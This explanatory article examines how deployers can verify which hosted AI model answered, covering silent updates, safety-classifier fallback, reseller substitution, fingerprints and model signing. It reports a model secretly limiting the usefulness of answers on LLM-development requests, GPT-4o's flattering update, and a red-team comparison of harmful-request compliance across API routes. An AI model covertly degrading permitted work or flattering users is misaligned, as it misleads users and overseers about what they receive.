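# Verifying the Identity of AI Models Used in High-Stakes Decisions

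## What it means to verify a hosted model

A hosted model is an AI model that runs on a provider's computers and that users reach over a network. Most organisations that use large language models (LLMs, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini) use them this way. Few have the chips, data and engineers needed to build and run a model themselves, according to *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the security of LLM services. Verifying a hosted model means establishing which model produced an answer, on better evidence than the provider's word.

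Most uses of a hosted model don't require verifying which model is answering. Verification matters when the answer feeds into a decision about somebody's mortgage, or about where to send soldiers. An organisation that makes such decisions carefully will have chosen, tested and approved a particular model for the job, and that approval doesn't cover a different model that answers in its place.

### A lender and a staff officer

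A bank might use a hosted model to assess mortgage applications. The model reads each application along with the pay slips and bank statements, and recommends approving it, declining it or charging a higher rate. A loan officer signs off, and the bank's contract names the model. PYMNTS's *AI Is Changing How Banks Decide Who Gets a Business Loan* (2026) describes real banks that let AI score borrowers and draft loan memos, often without updating their own rules.

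Now take a staff officer who has to move a brigade. The officer describes the operation, and a hosted model drafts the deployment plan: which units go, by which routes, in what order. The tools for this are already on military desks. When the US War Department (2025) launched GenAI.mil, its in-house AI platform, the first model on it was Google Cloud's Gemini for Government. Richards and Arrington (2026), in *The Machine Staff*, report that the department added ChatGPT Mil in August 2026, for planning and logistics work that involves a lot of documents. Three captains of the 101st Airborne Division, Chris Lajeunesse, Joseph Palazini and James Tulskie, describe in an article for the Modern War Institute how their brigade staff used AI tools in an exercise at Fort Polk. The plans officer talked through a defensive operation for twenty minutes, and half an hour later the staff had a first-draft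 operations order. (The officers had worked out the concept themselves, at the map. The AI wrote it up.)

The loan officer and the staff officer both see a name and an answer, but not the machine, the software on it, or the model that the software loaded. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) describes an exchange in which the user's program sends a name, which is only a string of characters, and receives text, with nothing to prove that the named model wrote it. *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) looks at programmers whose AI agents read files, edit code and run tests on the programmers' own computers. Each step leaves a local record, but the identity of the model directing the steps still rests on the name that the remote service advertises.

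### What sits behind the name

A model is essentially a very large file of numbers, called weights, that are set during training. Loading different weights into the same software produces a different model. Nobody can tell what a model will do by reading its weights, which is why Google (2025) calls models an "uninspectable collection of weights".

Providers often store a model's weights at lower precision than the developer released them in, to save memory and money. This rounding is called quantization. A model with 14 billion weights fills about 28 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and half that at 8 bits. The rounded copy usually gives similar but not identical answers, and *Ventor-QTest* (2026) notes that the rounding can affect accuracy on tasks. The name alone does not determine whether the rounded copy is still "the same model".

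Weights are also only part of what shapes an answer. The rest of the served configuration, in the list that Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, draw up, includes:

- system prompts, meaning standing instructions that the model receives ahead of the user's request
- filters that block some requests or answers
- the tools and document searches that feed the model material
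- settings such as how much randomness goes into the choice of words
- the serving software, the hardware, and the routing that decides which machine gets a request

Any of these can matter to the bank. If the provider leaves the weights alone but adds a line to the system prompt about being careful with financial advice, the model might hedge on self-employed applicants it used to approve, even though the answer would still carry the same model name.

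Two people with copies of ordinary software can check that the copies match by comparing their cryptographic hashes. A cryptographic hash is a short code computed from a file, and changing any part of the file changes the code. The bank can't check its hosted model this way because it doesn't have the file. It could ask the provider for the hash, but it would have to trust the provider's answer, and a hash of the weights wouldn't cover the prompt or the filters.

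### The chain from developer to applicant

Several parties stand between a model's developer and the people its answers affect. The developer trains the weights. A provider runs the model, and may be the developer itself, a cloud company, or a reseller that passes requests on to someone else. The deployer, here the bank or the military command, uses the answers to make or support decisions. The people affected are the applicant who is granted or refused the loan and the soldier who gets on the truck.

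How much the deployer can know depends on how the model is hosted. Zhou and colleagues distinguish a public service, where the provider exposes only an interface, from a private deployment, where the weights run in an environment that the customer controls or audits. They describe private deployments as common in finance, healthcare and government, so some banks and commands are better placed to verify their models than the two running cases suggest. Customers of resellers are worse off, because without some extra mechanism they can't check a reseller's claim that its model comes from a certain upstream provider.

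A single loan recommendation can depend on systems from at least two companies. According to HousingWire, the mortgage company Better.com lets loan officers use ChatGPT Enterprise, connected to Better's own Tinman engine, to underwrite loans against the guidelines of more than 45 institutional investors. An applicant may not know that a model was involved, or which one.

The verifier is whoever checks the model's identity, whether that is the deployer, an outside auditor or a regulator. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution*, observe that auditors, like customers, often have no way to inspect which configuration served a request. Zhou and colleagues reviewed seven groups of standards and regulations, including the EU AI Act and the risk framework of the US standards institute NIST, and found none that requires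 customers to be able to verify which model handled a request.

### Identity and fitness

A hosted model's identity (whether it is the model named in the contract) is separate from its fitness (whether it was tested for the job). People often confuse the two, but a model can meet either condition without meeting the other.

The identity claim can be true even when the fitness claim is false. Suppose the bank's provider serves exactly the named model, but the bank never tested that model on mortgage applications. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Bias in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting*, Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024) gave LLMs real loan applications, varying the applicant's race and credit score. The models recommended more denials and higher interest rates for Black applicants than for otherwise identical white ones, especially when the credit score was low or the loan was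 risky. Verifying identity would have confirmed which model made these recommendations, but it would not have detected the bias.

For the reverse case, suppose the staff officer's command tested two versions of a model on movement planning and both passed. The contract names the older version, but the provider has moved all its customers to the newer one without announcing it. The officer's plan therefore comes from a model that was tested for the job but isn't the one named in the contract. The command's records are wrong and it has grounds for complaint, but the plan may well be good.

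The Fort Polk exercise shows that a model can be unfit for a task even if nobody has swapped it for another. The three captains list wrong unit designations, inverted phase lines (the lines on a map that coordinate an advance), invented names for control measures, and travel times that were off by thirty to sixty minutes. Their section chiefs caught these errors by treating the AI's output as unchecked. Knowing for certain which model made the errors would not have removed any of them.

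A model's identity matters because test results are about a particular system. Richards and Arrington recount a trial at Nellis Air Force Base in which an AI tool produced courses of action in under a minute. Evaluators rated 97 percent of them viable, against 48 percent for human planners, who took about 19 minutes. They add that the tool came from a single vendor, which had cleaned up the data beforehand. The 97 percent figure applies to that tool working on that data. An officer who gets a plan from a different model under the same product name has no such figure to rely on. The new model might be better, but nobody has checked.

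Instead of verifying a model's identity, a deployer could in principle keep testing whatever model is being served. This would work tolerably for common errors but badly for rare ones, which take a lot of testing to find. It also would not help with a decision made last month by a model that is no longer available.

Project VAIL's *Building a Vocabulary for AI Assurance* gives loans and military deployments as cases where it is critical that decisions come from the same models that were "rigorously tested for these specific purposes". In another essay, Project VAIL imagines an officer planning a drone mission and asks how that officer could know that the model writing the plan is the one the department bought. The first essay's formulation is good, but it assumes that somebody did the rigorous testing, which proof of identity can't establish.

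VAIL also has an interest in the answer because it develops verification technology. Its chief executive, Manish Shah, made the case for that technology in the Resilient Cyber podcast episode *You Can't Trust What You Can't Verify*. Its products include a method for recognising models by their behaviour and a system for proving mathematically that a computation took place as claimed. VAIL's claims about how urgent the problem is and how well its tools solve it therefore deserve some skepticism. But university researchers such as Zhou and colleagues describe the same gap, so VAIL is not the only source for the problem's existence. VAIL compares its goal to the padlock in a web browser, which also illustrates a limit of verifying identity, since the padlock confirms which site you have reached but a fraudulent site can have one too.

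### When a test result still applies

Ristea and Mavroudis use three definitions to give the most careful account of what it takes for a test result to keep applying to a system.

Let *I* be the set of identifiers, such as model names, and *S* the set of system configurations that matter for a given kind of safety claim. A **resolution** is a mapping *r* from *I* to *S*, with an extra value ⊥ for identifiers that match no configuration. Any other identifier *i* resolves to the configuration *r*(*i*).

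A context *C* is the period, country, group of users, or combination of these for which someone wants to use a name *i*. The resolution of *i* is **stable** over *C* if *i* leads to the same configuration, apart from immaterial differences, on every observation within *C*.

A safety claim about the system called *i*, for use in *C*, is **bound** if the resolution is stable for *i* over *C* and *r*(*i*) is not ⊥. The second condition is needed because a name that always resolves to ⊥ would count as stable. Otherwise the claim is **unbound**. An unbound claim may still be true of the system the testers tested, but a later party can't reliably identify that system from the name.

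Downloadable software meets these conditions easily. A security auditor examines a piece of firmware and records its hash. Five years later, anyone with a copy can compute its hash and check whether it is the file that was audited. Ristea and Mavroudis point out that even in software, not every label works like this. In Git, the standard version control system for code, a branch name is updated to refer to each new version, while a hash always refers to the same one. A hosted model's name is more like a branch name, since the version it refers to can change.

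Suppose the bank tests its model in March and wants to rely on the result for a year in all its offices. In June, the provider replaces a filter that affects how the model treats applications. The model's name therefore refers to two configurations over the year, so the March result is unbound for the bank's intended use. The result is still bound for the shorter context of March to May, but the bank can limit its reliance to those months only if it learns that something changed in June.

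Under the formal definition, if a provider never changes anything, every claim about its model is bound, whether or not anyone outside can tell. Ristea and Mavroudis stress that the verifier never observes the configuration directly, only the outputs, the public documentation and whatever metadata the provider attaches. A claim can therefore be bound without the bank being able to know it, and verification has to close that gap.

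A good deal also hangs on the word "materially". Zhou and colleagues offer one way to pin it down. Write *M\** for the model in the contract and *S* (now in a different sense) for whatever actually answers. LLMs answer with some randomness, so for a given request *x* each yields a spread of possible answers with probabilities attached. The customer is getting the contracted model if, for every request *x* in its workload,

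*D*(*S*(*x*), *M\**(*x*)) ≤ *ε*

where *D* is a measure of distance between the two spreads that the parties agreed in the contract, and *ε* is a small allowance for harmless differences caused by hardware and the like. A quantized copy that stays within *ε* passes, and one that strays further is a breach.

This is a standard of behaviour, whereas Ristea and Mavroudis define sameness by configuration, and a model can meet one standard but fail the other. A provider might swap in a cheaper model that treats mortgage applications just as the old one did and differs only on poetry. That swap would satisfy the formula for a bank's mortgage workload, even though the configuration had changed. The behavioural standard seems closer to what a lender cares about, but it covers every request in the workload, including applications nobody has sent yet. Zhou and colleagues accept that a customer who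 sees only individual outputs can't detect a violation.

Identity claims also differ in how specific they are. Wang and colleagues separate claims about a model's family, its exact version, the service at a given address, and the routing of a single request, and they warn that evidence for one does not prove the others. If the bank tested one version, evidence that a model from the same family is answering does little to show that it is the tested version. An applicant who was turned down needs to know which model read their application, and a check of the service a week earlier can't establish that.

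## Why the model that answers may differ from the one named

The model behind a name often changes, usually for ordinary reasons. Providers improve their models, retire old ones, shift requests between machines and make mistakes. They announce many of these changes and explain others only weeks later. In one part of the market, sellers seem to charge for an expensive model and serve a cheaper one.

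### Updates under an unchanged name

A developer that improves a model can release the new version under the old name, so that customers get the improvement without editing their programs. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, does this openly. Its *Change Log* (2026) lists eleven successive versions under the name deepseek-chat between May 2024 and April 2026. Two of the switches between versions came a week apart, in September 2025. The March 2025 update raised the model's score on a mathematics competition from 39.6 to 59.4.

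A bank that tested deepseek-chat in February 2025 would have been using a noticeably different model under the same name by April. The bank would probably have welcomed the better arithmetic, but its figures for how often the model misread a pay slip would have described the old version. DeepSeek published a log entry about the change. The bank's software would have kept working as before, so someone at the bank had to read the log to learn that the model had changed.

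OpenAI gave no such notice in April 2025, when users of ChatGPT found that the model GPT-4o had become unusually agreeable. OpenAI later blamed a training update that gave too much weight to users' short-term approval, and it withdrew the update within four days. Ristea and Mavroudis, who recount the episode, point out that the label stayed "GPT-4o" throughout, so users couldn't tell which version they had. Four days is long enough to matter to a lender. A loan officer who asked the model to confirm a favourable first impression would have been more likely to get a yes. (OpenAI attaches an identifier to its answers that should signal changes of this kind, but the identifier itself keeps rotating, as the next section explains.)

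Ristea and Mavroudis also describe a case involving xAI's model Grok. In late December 2025, reports emerged that Grok could generate sexualised images of minors. The European Commission opened proceedings, and a group of US state attorneys general demanded corrective action. It remains unclear outside xAI which version of Grok produced the images, or which version the company deployed to fix the problem.

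An update can change a model's answers without changing its weights. In March and April 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, complained that its answers had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three separate changes in the products built around the model. The API, the interface that customers' own programs use to reach the model, was unaffected. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), each change reached a different share of users on its own schedule, so people reported very different symptoms. Anthropic had fixed all three by 20 April. Even if a deployer had been able to check the weights during those six weeks, the check would not have revealed the problem.

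### Retired names that lead to another model

After a provider withdraws a model, some customers' programs still request it. The provider can return an error, which stops those programs, or pass the requests to a successor, which keeps the programs running on a model their owners didn't choose.

DeepSeek retired V4 Flash on 10 September 2026 and now sends requests for deepseek-v4-flash to V4.1 Flash, an arrangement it calls temporary. V4.1 Flash is a new design with 552 billion weights, compared with 284 billion in V4 Flash.

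DeepSeek planned to do the same with V4 Pro, its larger and more expensive model. DeepSeek (2026) announced that from 14 September every V4 Pro request would go to V4.1 Flash, at the lower Flash price, until a V4.1 Pro was ready. The redirection never happened. DeepSeek first announced the plan on 9 September and dropped it on the 11th, citing demand from users, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek将继续提供V4 Pro API调用服务* (2026), a Chinese news report. The company's launch notice still describes the redirection as going ahead, but V4 Pro continues, according to its change log. A bank that relied on the notice would be wrong about which model it was using.

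DeepSeek justified the plan by saying that V4.1 Flash outperformed V4 Pro, which is true of some tasks. *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash Pricing* (2026), by Yotta Labs, a company that sells access to V4 Pro, lists DeepSeek's own test scores. V4.1 Flash scored higher on a test of software engineering (74.2 against 62.7) and lower on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge (36.8 against 42.7). Neither test has much to do with mortgages, so the scores don't show whether the switch would have been an upgrade for a mortgage lender.

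The same name can also refer to different models at different companies. In mid-September 2026, a request for deepseek-v4-flash reached V4.1 Flash at DeepSeek. At the cloud host CloudBase, it reached the preview version of V4 Flash, which CloudBase planned to take offline on 27 September, according to its *Notice on the Offline of DeepSeek-V4-Flash Preview Model*. CloudBase offered the July version of V4 Flash under a separate name, although DeepSeek had used deepseek-v4-flash for that version until a few days earlier. A test report that gave only the name "deepseek-v4-flash" could have been about any of the three.

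### Fallback when a safety filter fires

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with classifiers that check every request. These are smaller AI systems trained to recognise certain topics, and they look mainly for requests for help with cyberattacks or with biology that could contribute to a weapon. When a classifier flags a request, a weaker Claude model can answer in Fable's place. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, this is because the weaker model can't give a malicious user as much help.

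Users of Anthropic's apps see a notice, and a label on the answer shows which model wrote it. Businesses that use the API get a refusal unless they have switched on the fallback. If they have, the response includes the name of the model that answered.

*Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) explains that once a conversation has fallen back from Fable to a weaker model, later requests in it can go straight to the weaker model, with no marker in the text of the answer. The usage data attached to the answer does show which model wrote it. A bank that logs the model it asked for, instead of the one in the usage data, will record Fable for answers that Fable didn't write.

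According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the filters also check files, search results and anything else the model takes in, so material the user never typed can trigger a switch. Anthropic says the filters are intentionally broad, and drug design is among the topics they cover. Suppose a bank uses Fable to assess business loans. Fable would assess a bakery's application, but a technical appendix in a drug-design company's application might trigger a switch to another model. The bank would then be judging its applicants with two different models, and it may have tested only one. An annex on cyber operations in a staff officer's planning file might also trigger a switch.

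At launch, every fallback went to a model called Opus 4.8. Biology fallbacks now go to Opus 5, while cybersecurity fallbacks still go to Opus 4.8. Anthropic updated the biology filter on 6 August 2026, starting with its own platform, with Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds to follow. So for a while, the same request could get a Fable answer on one platform and an Opus answer on another.

Under one of Fable's original safeguards, Anthropic limited how useful the model's answers were to requests about developing advanced LLMs, without telling the user. Customers know this only because Anthropic had disclosed it in the model's system card, the long technical document that accompanies a release. After what the software developer Simon Willison describes as a "huge outcry", Anthropic apologised and made these requests fall back visibly, as it already did under the other safeguards.

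### Load balancing and software faults

A large provider runs many copies of each model and spreads requests across them. It can also deliberately send different users to different configurations. Ristea and Mavroudis mention gradual rollouts, experiments on some users, and versions for particular countries or accounts.

Users often suspect that providers quietly serve a weaker model when demand is high. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* denies that this happens with Claude, whatever the demand, time of day or server load. Outsiders can't confirm the denial, but providers have other ways to manage high demand. DeepSeek, for instance, charges twice as much at peak hours.

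Anthropic issued the denial while explaining why Claude's answers had deteriorated in August and September 2025. It found three faults in the serving software.

The first fault was in the routing. From 5 August, some requests for the model Sonnet 4 went to servers that Anthropic had set up for much longer documents, which made the answers worse. This affected 0.8 percent of requests until 29 August, when a routine change in load balancing sent more requests to the wrong servers. The share peaked at 16 percent during one hour on 31 August. The routing was "sticky", so a user sent to the wrong server once was likely to be sent there again. The share was much lower on the big cloud platforms, peaking at 0.18 percent on Amazon Bedrock and staying below 0.0004 percent on Google's Vertex AI.

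A second fault, introduced on 25 August, occasionally gave a high probability to words that made no sense in context. Some people who asked questions in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of the answer.

The third fault was the hardest to find. An LLM writes by calculating a probability for every possible next word and picking one of the more likely ones. To save time, Anthropic's software used an approximate method to find the most likely words. A bug in the compiler (the program that translates the software into instructions for the chip) sometimes made this method return completely wrong results, but only for certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests the chip processes together). So whether the bank's loan application was handled properly could have depended on how many other people were using the model at that moment.

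None of the three faults changed the weights. Anthropic's own tests missed them, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. User complaints prompted the investigation. Anthropic said on 12 September, in a page of status notices titled *Model output quality* (2025), that it had identified the causes. It published the full explanation on 17 September, six weeks after the first fault began. A bank could have made many lending decisions in that time, and it would have had no way to find out later which ones had passed through a faulty server.

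### Quantization

Hosts quantize models, rounding their weights to fewer bits, to fit them on fewer chips. DeepSeek's V4 Flash has 284 billion weights, which would fill 284 gigabytes at 8 bits each and 142 at 4 bits. DeepSeek released the model in a mixture of the two that takes up 166.9 gigabytes, so even the official copy is heavily rounded. *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again*, an article on the DeepLearning.AI site, mentions a third-party 3-bit version that runs on a machine with 110 gigabytes of memory.

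Some hosts publish the precision at which they run a model. Doubleword's sales page, *DeepSeek V4-Flash 0731*, lists the model in both 4-bit and 8-bit form. If a host doesn't publish the precision, customers can't tell it from the model's name, and the host keeps whatever it saves on chips by using lower precision. Gao and colleagues' audit of commercial endpoints, discussed under testing from outside, looked for differences of this kind.

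### Resellers that seem to serve something else

*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence of outright substitution. It audits "shadow APIs", services that resell access to models such as GPT-5 through the reseller's own account, don't disclose where they send requests, and operate where the developer doesn't sell. Many of their customers are researchers in China, who can't reach OpenAI's API directly.

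To find the services, the team started with 2,113 papers with public code from two 2024 conferences. Ninety-two of these used LLMs through an API, 21 of them through a shadow service. The researchers then searched the code-sharing site GitHub for those services' web addresses, found more papers and services, and repeated the search until nothing new turned up. They ended with 17 services and 187 papers, 116 of them accepted by peer-reviewed conferences or journals. Fifteen of the services belonged to individuals with no verifiable identity. Four of the 17 have since shut down.

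Between September and December 2025, the team tested three of the services, labeled A, E and H, in depth. It tested eight models at each, for a total of 24 endpoints (the addresses where programs reach particular models). It sent each endpoint a set of questions and compared the answers with those of known models. Eleven of the 24 failed this fingerprint check because their answers most resembled those of a model other than the one advertised. Another three matched the right model, but only loosely.

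| Model on sale | Service | Closest match |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | A and E | GLM-4-9B, a small open model |
| GPT-4o-mini | H | Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model |
| DeepSeek-Chat | H | Gemma 2 9B, a small open model |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | A and H | DeepSeek-Chat, which skips the reasoning step |
| DeepSeek-Chat | A | an older version of the same model |
| GPT-4o-mini | A | GPT-4o, a larger model |
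| GPT-5-mini | H | GPT-5, a larger model |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | A and E | Gemini 2.5 Flash, a newer model |

The last four mismatches are odd, because the customer apparently got a larger or newer model than the one they paid for. Some could be fingerprinting errors. But service A charged about seven times the official price for Gemini 2.0 Flash, so it could have served the newer model and still made a large profit.

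The fingerprinting tool matched two supposed GPT-5 endpoints to GLM-4-9B, but on competition mathematics they scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the real GPT-5. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this gap is much smaller than expected from a model with 9 billion weights. It seems likelier that the endpoints were running a stronger model that was not on the tool's list, and that the tool returned the closest match. That would still be a substitution, though a less crude one.

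The biggest loss of accuracy came from three endpoints that passed the fingerprint check as Gemini 2.5 Flash. On MedQA, a set of questions from US medical licensing exams, Google's official version got 83.82 percent right, while the versions sold by the three shadow services got about 37 percent. On a test of legal reasoning, accuracy fell by more than 40 points. The researchers guess that the services ran the real model but cut back the reasoning it does before answering, which costs money. They add that a fingerprint check would also miss shortened inputs and badly chosen settings. The three services agreed with the official model on almost exactly the same share of medical questions (between 49.57 and 49.65 percent), which might mean that they all bought from the same supplier, but there isn't enough data to confirm this.

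The team tested its fingerprinting method on endpoints it had set up itself, so it knew which model each one ran. The method wrongly flagged endpoints running the named model 3 percent of the time and missed substitutes 5 percent of the time. With 24 endpoints, a 3 percent error rate would produce about one false alarm, but the audit found eleven mismatches. However, the trial covered only three kinds of substitution, so the error rates on the open market could be higher. The evidence is good enough to show that something was wrong at several of these endpoints, though it is weaker on which model each one ran.

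The audit also doesn't prove that anyone meant to cheat. A reseller may have bought access from another reseller and been fooled itself. As the researchers say, the results apply to three services during one autumn, not to the other 14.

A bank or a defence ministry would rarely buy from a shadow service. It would buy from the developer or through a documented cloud channel such as Microsoft's Azure OpenAI, under a contract with a registered company. The audit deliberately excluded such channels, so its 45.83 percent figure does not apply to them. Shadow services could still affect a bank indirectly if its staff choose a model based on published research, because some of that research may describe a different model from the one in its title.

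### Why substitution can pay

The provider knows which model it is running, but the customer sees only a name and a price. Zhang and colleagues compare this to what economists call a "market for lemons", where only the sellers know the quality of the goods. A dishonest reseller has lower costs and can undercut an honest one, which has to pay for the real model and can't prove that it did. Paying more doesn't protect buyers either, because higher prices did not go with better accuracy in the audit. Some resellers now display badges saying their models have been verified, but dishonest resellers can display them too.

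A reseller can save a lot by secretly substituting a cheaper model. Suppose it charges DeepSeek's official price for V4 Pro but passes the requests to V4.1 Flash. Providers bill by the token, which is a fragment of a word. At the peak prices that IT之家 lists, a million tokens of input cost 9 yuan on V4 Pro and 2 yuan on V4.1 Flash, and a million tokens of output cost 27 yuan and 8 yuan. If a bank sends 10,000 loan applications a month, each with 20,000 tokens of documents and a 2,000-token answer, it pays the reseller 2,340 yuan. The reseller pays DeepSeek 560 yuan and keeps 1,780, or 76 percent of the bill. That is only about $260 a month, far too little to justify the risk to the bank's loans, but the reseller makes the choice and can do the same to all its customers.

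Secret substitution is profitable because the customer keeps paying the named model's price. Announced switches don't create this incentive if the price changes too. DeepSeek intended to bill redirected V4 Pro requests at the Flash rate, and Anthropic charges for a fallback answer at the rate of the model that produced it.

Whether it is worth the risk depends on the seller. Let *v* be the number of tokens sold, *g* the saving per token, *q* the chance of getting caught, and *L* what the seller would lose if that happened. Ignoring any scruples, substitution pays when

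*vg* > *qL*

For an anonymous individual, *L* is close to zero, since they can close one website and open another. For a large cloud company, *L* includes its reputation, its other customers and any remedies under the contract and the law, which a later section covers. Such a company would be foolish to pass off a small open model as GPT-5. It is more likely to be tempted to quantize the model more heavily or reduce its reasoning a little, because *q* is then much lower. The answers change only slightly, and a customer who notices can't easily tell a deliberate saving from a bug.

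## What names, version numbers and signed files can prove

A deployer using a hosted model gets several labels for it: the name the deployer requests, often a version, the fields attached to each response, and the developer's documentation. A deployer that downloads the weights may also get a signature. The labels on a hosted model all come from the provider, so a dishonest provider can make them meaningless. Even when the provider is honest, some labels identify the model much more precisely than others.

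### Names that move and names that stay put

The least specific label is an alias, a name that the provider points at whichever version is current. Google switches its alias gemini-flash-latest with every new release of that type of model and emails customers two weeks ahead. It switched the alias to Gemini 3.5 Flash on 19 May 2026, according to a copy of Google's release notes on Tech Dev Notes (2026). OpenAI's chat-latest changes more often, and OpenAI's *Changelog* lists four new versions of it between 5 May and 6 August 2026. A bank that used it would have had to repeat its tests about once a month. OpenAI recommends other models for production use.

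A snapshot is a model name that is supposed to always refer to the same version. Many snapshot names contain a date, as in gpt-4o-2024-08-06. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page says snapshots "let you lock in a specific version of the model". But the only snapshot it lists is gpt-6-astra, which has no date, so a customer can't tell from the name alone whether it is a snapshot or an alias.

Anthropic's names are even easier to misread. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for the most recent dated snapshot of that model, but claude-sonnet-4-6 is itself a snapshot, because Anthropic stopped putting dates in its names with the 4.6 generation. Whoever drafts the bank's contract would need to know this to use the right name.

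Providers also differ in what they promise about a snapshot. Anthropic promises never to change a snapshot's weights, but it may change the request router, the safety classifiers and the software that picks each word. It warns that these changes occasionally affect the model's behaviour slightly. Google says only that its stable models "usually don't change".

Two entries in OpenAI's changelog describe changes to models whose names stayed the same. On 3 February 2026, the company made GPT-5.2 about 40 percent faster without changing its weights. On 13 March, it fixed a bug in GPT-5.4's image encoder, the component that turns pictures into something the model can process, and told customers that some uses might improve. A bank that uses GPT-5.4 to read photographs of pay slips would want to know about the second change, because any error rates it measured before 13 March are for the version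 with the bug.

Snapshots don't last, either. In *Clarification needed*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer quotes a notice that several GPT-5 snapshots will shut down on 10 December 2026, including gpt-5-2025-08-07, about sixteen months after the date in its name. The customer runs a snapshot of GPT-5 mini in production and can't tell from the notice whether the plain name gpt-5-mini will stop working too. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page lists shutdown dates and suggested replacements, and gave users of some older image models six months' warning. A request for a retired model on Google Cloud typically returns an error, according to its *model versions* page. For a lender, an error is safer than a silent switch to a successor. Either way, if an applicant later disputes a refusal, the lender can't run the application through the old model again.

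### Labels attached to the answer

The response usually includes a "model" field. OpenAI's *Chat*, an API reference page, defines it as the model used for the response. The field is worth logging because an honest provider can use it to report a switch like the Fable fallback.

A dishonest host can put anything in the model-name field of its responses. Many hosts serve models with an open-source program called vLLM, and Red Hat's *vLLM server arguments* describes a setting that determines what this field contains. A host could load a small model, enter the name of a large one, and return that name with every answer. The setting also has innocent uses, such as replacing a long file path with a short name. Asking the model for its name is no more reliable, as the next section explains.

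OpenAI's system_fingerprint, a short code returned with each response, was meant to be more specific. OpenAI describes it as representing "the backend configuration that the model runs with". If the code changed, customers were supposed to infer that something behind the model name had changed.

Ristea and Mavroudis tested whether the code is stable enough to identify a system. Between 11 March and 10 May 2026, they collected 11,600 responses from each of six OpenAI model names, 69,600 in total. They sent the requests in batches of 100 from one account at one US address, always with the same prompt, the same seed (a number that controls the random choices) and a temperature of 0, which makes the model choose the most likely words. Because all of this was fixed, any variation in the code had to come from OpenAI's side.

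| Model name | Different fingerprints | Share of the commonest one |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | 37 | 18.8% |
| gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | 77 | 14.8% |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | 129 | 10.2% |
| gpt-4o | 137 | 10.4% |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | 163 | 8.4% |
| gpt-4.1 | 223 | 7.2% |

If the bank had recorded the most common fingerprint for its model and treated any other as a sign of change, more than 80 percent of requests would have triggered a false or at least useless alarm, even with the most stable of the six.

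A customer who collected enough fingerprints could have worked out which snapshot an alias pointed to. The alias gpt-4o shared 121 fingerprints with the August 2024 snapshot, 94 percent of all those seen for that snapshot. This matches OpenAI's documentation, which lists that snapshot as the alias's target. The alias gpt-4.1 overlapped similarly with its April 2025 snapshot, while the other two snapshots shared no fingerprints with any other name.

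The 223 fingerprints don't show that OpenAI used 223 models, or that it changed any weights at all. The company doesn't publish what goes into the fingerprint, and a large fleet of machines could produce many fingerprints from a single model. vLLM's documentation describes a similar fingerprint. By default, it combines the software version, the way the model is split across chips, and a hash of the server's settings, so the same weights get one fingerprint on two chips and another on four. The operator can also replace it with any text. OpenAI's scheme may be quite different.

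Ristea and Mavroudis conclude from the fingerprints that none of the six names, dated or undated, leads to a stable enough configuration. That goes a bit further than their data, because their own definition includes only material differences, and counting fingerprint codes doesn't show whether any difference affected an answer. They do establish that the fingerprint can't link a test result to a system. They call it the most detailed identifier that providers currently offer, but OpenAI now marks it as deprecated and leaves it out of its newer Responses interface.

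### One version string, two behaviours

Conversely, a model's behaviour can differ under the same label. In June 2026 a researcher sent 100 harmful requests to gemini-3.1-pro-preview through Google's API and, at the same time, through OpenRouter, a company that passes requests on to many providers. A panel of eleven AI graders judged that the model complied with 57 percent of the requests through OpenRouter and 12 percent through Google.

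The researcher then compared two routes that OpenRouter labels as different Google services. Both reported the same version, gemini-3.1-pro-preview-20260219, but on a stricter count, one complied with 27 of the 100 requests and the other with 2. Nearly all the disagreement in the original comparison was over moderately harmful requests, such as help with fraud or breaking into computers. Both routes refused most of the worst requests. A staff officer planning a cyber operation might therefore get a plan through one route and a refusal through the other.

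This result covers one model on one router, and the route labels are OpenRouter's own. It doesn't show that the weights differed, because a hidden system prompt could have caused the gap, and an outsider can't see what OpenRouter forwards. But the version string didn't help tell the two routes apart.

A system card or model card contains far more information than a name, and deployers should read it. But it describes the model on one date, and Ristea and Mavroudis point out that later readers can't use it to check whether the configuration is still the same. A card that gave a single refusal rate for this Gemini model on these requests would have been wrong about at least one of the routes.

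### Signing the files

A deployer that can get hold of the weights can use much stronger evidence. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, has a standard way of signing models, which Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe. It works like this:

1. The publisher computes a cryptographic hash of every file in the model: the weights, the configuration files, and the tokenizer, which cuts text into the fragments the model reads.
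2. It writes a list of the files and their hashes. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* calls this list the manifest.
3. It signs the list with a private key that only it holds, and publishes the signature in a separate file.
4. The recipient uses the matching public key to check that the signature is valid and comes from the expected publisher.
5. The recipient hashes its own copies of the files and compares the results with the list. If everything matches, it loads the model.

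In symbols, let *H* be the hash function and let the publisher's files be *f*₁, …, *f*ₙ, with paths *p*₁, …, *p*ₙ. The list is *L* = ((*p*₁, *H*(*f*₁)), …, (*p*ₙ, *H*(*f*ₙ))) and the signature is *σ* = Sign(*L*). A recipient with files *g*₁, …, *g*ₙ accepts them if *σ* is a valid signature on *L* and

*H*(*g*ᵢ) = *H*(*f*ᵢ) for every *i*

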